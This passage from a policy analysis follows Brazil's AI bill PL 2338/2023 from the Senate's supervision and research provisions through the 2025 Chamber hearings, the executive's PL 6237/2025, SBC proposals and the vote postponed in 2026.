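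The SBC had asked for transparency, audits and equal performance across populations. The text provides for the first. It requires measures against bias but does not set equal performance as a standard. Auditability is a principle in article 3, yet article 18 does not oblige anyone to commission an outside audit. Regulators may accredit bodies to check compliance, under article 34 of the 3 December draft. (The deletion of article 31 means that later articles may have different numbers in the approved text.)

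### The SIA and the ANPD

The December draft gives the ANPD a limited version of the central role it had asked the Senate for. Article 45 creates the SIA and makes the ANPD its coordinator. The other members are the sector regulators, a council for regulatory cooperation, and a committee of AI experts and scientists. The article reserves no seat for scientific societies, and the federal executive decides the membership. An amendment proposed three places for business confederations, but Gomes replied that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors of society.

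The ANPD issues general rules, for example on impact assessments and serious incidents. Sector regulators write the specific rules for their markets, and their view prevails on technical matters there. Where no sector regulator exists, the ANPD has full power to make rules, inspect and punish. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus complained that two provisions duplicated this power and concentrated too much authority in the ANPD. The provisions do repeat each other almost word for word, but the power they grant applies only where no sector regulator exists.

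This arrangement partly meets the SBC's request to avoid duplicate rules. A company in a regulated sector has one main supervisor for AI, but must still follow the ANPD's general rules and, if it handles personal data, the data protection law. A later bill reopened the question of the SIA.

### Research, testing and small firms

Article 1 excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Data protection, consumer, environmental and copyright law still apply, and testing under real conditions must comply with the AI law itself.

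The exemption depends on the stage of the work, not on who does it. One amendment would have exempted AI developed specifically for scientific research, but Gomes rejected it because he considered the existing exemption broad enough. It is broad enough for most laboratory work, but a university that puts a research tool into regular service is not exempt merely because its aims are scientific.

The same article tells the SIA to create simplified regimes for three kinds of project:

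- open and free standards and formats, unless they are high risk
- innovation and scientific research in industry that builds up national technology
- projects in the public interest, or that serve industrial and science policy or address Brazilian problems.

Article 7 of the Senate text has the ANPD consider a company's size, and start-ups in particular, when it sets deadlines and procedures for explanations, but the text has no separate category for small firms. Article 26 allows simpler impact assessments for some types of developer or deployer.

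The text only partly provides the legal certainty that the SBC wanted for companies to innovate. It provides for relief, but a start-up cannot know how much until the SIA writes the rules. The text comes somewhat closer to meeting the society's request for periodic revision. Marcos Rogério had proposed that Congress review the law within three years. According to Senado Federal, Gomes adopted a softer clause, article 78, under which the SIA periodically studies whether the law needs updating. The Senate's version is not a minimal law, as it has at least 78 articles, compared with ten in PL 21/2020.

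### A diagnostic model, from laboratory to hospital

Suppose that a public university trains a model to detect eye disease in retinal images, tests it, and then licenses it to a hospital.

The research exemption applies while the team trains the model and tests it on stored images. During this stage, the AI law requires no preliminary or impact assessment, but data protection law governs the patients' images. The team should still keep good records. Once the university releases the model, article 18 will require a record of the governance measures taken during development, which would be hard to reconstruct reliably three years later.

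**Testing with patients.** When doctors try the model in a working clinic, they must comply with the law because they are testing it under real conditions. Patients then have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system and, if it is high risk, to an explanation and human review. It is less clear whether the impact assessment is due yet, because Article 25 ties that duty to putting a system on the market, which has not happened. It would be more cautious to complete the assessment before the trial, so that it can help protect the patients taking part.

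Licensing the model to the hospital puts it on the market, even if the licence is free, because article 4 covers both paid and free release. This makes the university a developer. Article 14 treats diagnostic aids as high risk when they pose a relevant risk to physical or mental integrity, and a missed eye disease can leave a patient blind. Before release, the university must therefore finish the impact assessment and share it with the sector regulator, which in health would probably be Anvisa. It must also test the model's safety, take measures against bias and give the hospital the information it needs to interpret the results.

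As a public body, the university has further duties under article 23, including setting access rules that require a record of who used the system and why. It must also publish its preliminary assessment. Article 23 does not explain how this fits with article 12, which makes that assessment voluntary. A simplified regime for projects in the public interest might reduce some of this work, if the SIA creates one that covers high-risk health systems.

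The hospital that uses the model is the deployer. It must document its use of the model and the human oversight, check for accuracy and discriminatory results among its own patients, and handle requests for explanation and review. If the model starts missing disease in images from a new camera, and the hospital recognises a serious and unexpected risk, the hospital must alert the regulator and the university immediately. If the hospital later uses the model's scores to decide who gets surgery first, it has changed the model's purpose and takes over the developer's duties for that use.

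## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025–2026

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. In May, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set up a special committee to examine it in place of several standing committees. Luísa Canziani chaired the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025). If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes.

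Canziani promised a more technical debate that would include developers and business. In an interview in Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), she named risk management, copyright and the effects on small and medium developers as matters to revise. Her point about developers was close to the SBC's 2024 concern for start-ups. The committee planned to hold hearings from June to September, then write a report and vote on it, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025).

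### The society's turn to speak

Cleber Zanchettin spoke for the SBC on 10 June 2025, at the first hearing with outside speakers. The panel also included the Finance Ministry, two business representatives, Laura Schertel from the jurists' commission, and Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, which does research and training on data protection.

Brasscom's *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), a slide deck from the technology industry association, reproduces the five questions the speakers had to answer: what Brazil's legislative strategy should be, what regulation the country needs now, which systems it should regulate and how, what problems regulation should address, and which models suit Brazil. In its AI plan, the SBC had answered the second question with a minimal law but left the third open, so the hearing was a good opportunity to answer it.

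It is unclear whether Zanchettin did so. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) lists him as a speaker but leaves names out of its summaries of the speeches. There is no known written contribution from the SBC to the committee, so his appearance shows that the society took part but not what it wanted. The Chamber keeps recordings and transcripts on the committee's website.

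### Who spoke at the hearings

Data Privacy Brasil published the study by Rodrigues and colleagues in October 2025. The researchers followed the hearings, summarised the speeches and checked the later summaries against official minutes. They sorted speakers into four sectors by the affiliation on the participant list. Their figures cover eleven hearings, from 10 June to 30 September, and exclude the meeting on the work plan and the regional seminars that began in October.

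The table compares their published shares with a simple count of the 71 speakers named in their hearing tables.

| Sector | Published share | Speakers named | Share of speakers named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 24 | 33.8% |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 | 29.6% |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 | 19.7% |
| Technical and scientific community | 15.0% | 12 | 16.9% |

The published shares add up to only 97.4%. They are averages of the percentages for each hearing, so one speaker on a panel of five counts for more than one on a panel of eight. The 15% figure for the technical community seems to be wrong, because it matches the average only if the 30 September hearing, which had two technical speakers, is counted as having none. Including them gives an average of 17.6%.

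Rodrigues and colleagues counted Zanchettin as civil society, so their 15% for the technical community does not include the SBC. Moving him would give the technical community and civil society 13 speakers each. They also listed Conexis, an association of telecommunications companies, under civil society in one table and under the private sector in another. Moving Conexis to the private sector as well would leave civil society with the fewest speakers.

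They acknowledged that some organisations are hard to classify and that many people have more than one affiliation. But they did not consistently follow their own rule of counting associations made up only of companies as private, and listed representatives of record companies and book publishers as civil society. Counting these representatives as private would strengthen the study's main finding, that business had the most speakers.

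The count is also incomplete, because the tables omit a hearing on 10 September 2025 that appears in a Chamber transcript. The study's independence is in question too, since Bioni is a director of Data Privacy Brasil and spoke at the hearings. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote that their study did not express the organisation's position, but their conclusion sets out how Brazil should regulate AI in the organisation's name.

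The number of speakers is a poor measure of influence, and the technical category includes lawyers such as Schertel. The sessions without technical speakers are more informative. There were none on 6 August, when the committee discussed who should supervise AI, and four of the seven speakers came from government. Technical speakers had half the places on 26 August, when the subject was infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes.

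### What the speakers disputed

Some speakers thought no single definition of AI could fit such varied risks and preferred rules for each sector. Others found the boundaries of "excessive risk" too uncertain. Speakers also disagreed about whether to regulate foundation models, the large general models that companies build products on, separately from those products. One proposal compared the model to an engine and the finished system to a car.

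The comparison is helpful because an engine maker cannot know every vehicle that will use its engine. But a defect in the engine affects all of them, so the law would still need some duties for the model's developer. The Senate text already partly meets this need by requiring a preliminary assessment for general-purpose and generative AI.

Some public-sector representatives wanted AI in public services to count as high risk only when it acts with a high degree of autonomy. This would exempt simple administrative tools, but it could also exempt a program that ranks benefit claims for an official who almost always accepts the ranking. Although the official formally makes the decision, the result for the applicant is much the same as if it were automated.

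Business representatives proposed a "safe harbour", under which the law would presume that companies following international technical standards comply with it. Start-ups would then know in advance what to do, the kind of certainty the SBC had asked for. However, following a standard for documenting tests does not ensure that an AI system treats people fairly, so regulators would need to be able to rebut the presumption.

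Rodrigues and colleagues identified shared computing infrastructure as an "emerging theme" that the Senate had not explored in depth. Their test was whether an idea appeared in the Senate's final report, so an "emerging" idea was not necessarily new. The SBC had proposed a shared national infrastructure for researchers in 2024. The proposal at the Chamber's hearings was instead for a public platform for start-ups and small companies.

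The study also concluded that regulation and innovation reinforce each other. The hearings can show that many speakers believed this, but testimony is weak evidence that it is true. According to the study, the academic speakers agreed on the importance of fundamental rights, impact assessments and accountability, but their agreement cannot be taken as the SBC's own view.

By the end of the hearings, committee members were complaining that Brazil was moving too slowly. One told Correio Braziliense (*País segue na retaguarda da IA*, 2025) that generative AI had changed the debate by the time the bill reached the Chamber. That is a fair criticism of the original draft, but less so of the Senate text, which covers systems that generate content.

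### The executive's bill on supervision

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025, most likely to avoid a constitutional challenge. Under Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution, only the president may propose bills that create bodies in the federal executive, but PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The articles in it that create the SIA could therefore be challenged in court.

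The executive's text, which IAB's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026) reproduces, also changes who is in charge. The Senate had made the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA. The executive's text would put a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top, to formulate, coordinate and supervise national AI policy. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, which would remain the designated authority with its own powers under article 5.

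A council of ministers could settle disagreements between departments and connect regulation with spending on research and computing, two issues the SBC had treated as one problem. But ministries also use AI. If the justice ministry had a seat, for example, it would help direct policy on the facial recognition that police forces use. The text lets the council supervise policy but not individual cases, though this separation may be hard to maintain when the ANPD's head sits among ministers. A regulation would set up the council, so Congress would not choose its member ministries.

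The executive's bill also creates an advisory committee on regulation and innovation (CRIA), with representatives of civil society and business, especially those who adopt AI and people affected by it. A scientific society might qualify as civil society. Gomes had refused to reserve places in the SIA for business confederations.

If the Chamber removes the SIA from PL 2338/2023 and the executive's bill then stalls, companies could have duties that no authority is clearly responsible for enforcing. If the Chamber keeps the SIA in both bills, it has to reconcile two different structures. The SBC has no recorded position on PL 6237/2025.

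### What SBC publications proposed in 2026

In the January 2026 issue of *Computação Brasil*, three former SBC officers published an article on responsible AI, *Promoção da evolução responsável de Inteligência Artificial e tecnologias correlatas* (Carvalho, Medeiros and Meira Jr., 2026). The signed article gives their views, not the society's, and does not mention PL 2338/2023. They called for "solid foundations" for regulation and for clear ethical requirements, with metrics, acceptable thresholds, and processes to verify and accredit systems.

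They also distinguished an AI model, generally a mathematical function, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components to do something useful. The comparison of engine and car rests on this distinction. Testing a model alone can miss failures in the system. For example, a hospital might test a model on stored images and find it accurate, then discover that the software attaches the results to the wrong patients.

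Thresholds would make the bill's duties easier to check. The Senate text requires reasonable efforts against bias, but a company and a regulator could disagree about what is reasonable. A regulator could instead require a diagnostic model to detect a minimum share of diseased eyes in each group of patients. A program that ranks job applicants is harder to test this way because there is no agreed list of who should have been hired. Carvalho and colleagues accepted that ethical principles are abstract and vary with context, but did not say who should choose the thresholds or whether they should be compulsory.

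In May 2026 an SBC working group on data centres addressed the details of REDATA, a proposed tax regime under PL 278/2026 that would exempt data centre equipment from several taxes. To qualify, companies would have to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market, use clean or renewable energy, consume no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, and put the equivalent of 2% of the value of the exempted products into research.

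The group knew of no study that supported these figures. In *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho da SBC sobre Políticas de Incentivos*, Santos, Silva and colleagues therefore called for careful regulation, designed with help from researchers. They considered it essential to involve civil society, specialists in computing and sustainability, and organisations that represent researchers, such as the SBC, alongside government and companies.

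They also wanted experts to approve a plan of each project's economic, social and environmental impacts before a company could join the regime. Independent audits would follow, and companies that broke the conditions could lose their benefits. The telecommunications, energy and water regulators could help with the audits, while Brazil began to discuss a regulatory agency for information technology.

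This answers, for data centres, the question of who should do the auditing, which the SBC's AI plan had left open. The same answer may not suit AI systems. Joining REDATA is voluntary and brings a tax benefit, so the state can reasonably demand a lot in return, whereas the AI bill would impose duties on companies, including small ones, that receive nothing from the state. Santos and colleagues also did not say whether their proposed agency should regulate AI or how it would share work with the ANPD.

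The group described its recommendations as its consolidated position and a contribution to the debate, not a definitive statement, and invited others in the computing community to publish different views. The SBC commissioned and published the report, but the recommendations are not necessarily all official SBC positions. None of the recommendations is about PL 2338/2023.

### The postponed vote

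Rodrigues and colleagues had expected the special committee's report in December 2025. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) reported that AI was on Congress's agenda for the second week of June 2026. On 9 June, however, Motta ruled out a vote that week, and Ribeiro was still writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.

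Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. This was a sensible precaution, since the Senate would have the last word on any amendments. It also meant finishing the report would not be enough to bring the bill to a vote.

By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum in which companies still had to meet strict new rules from the electoral court. Data protection and consumer law also apply to AI, so "vacuum" is too strong. But neither includes the bill's list of high-risk uses or its algorithmic impact assessment, and start-ups still could not tell which version of those provisions to prepare for.

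On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no known report of a vote on it since then. On 3 December the Chamber passed a separate competition bill on large technology companies, which would stop platforms from favouring their own products, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026).
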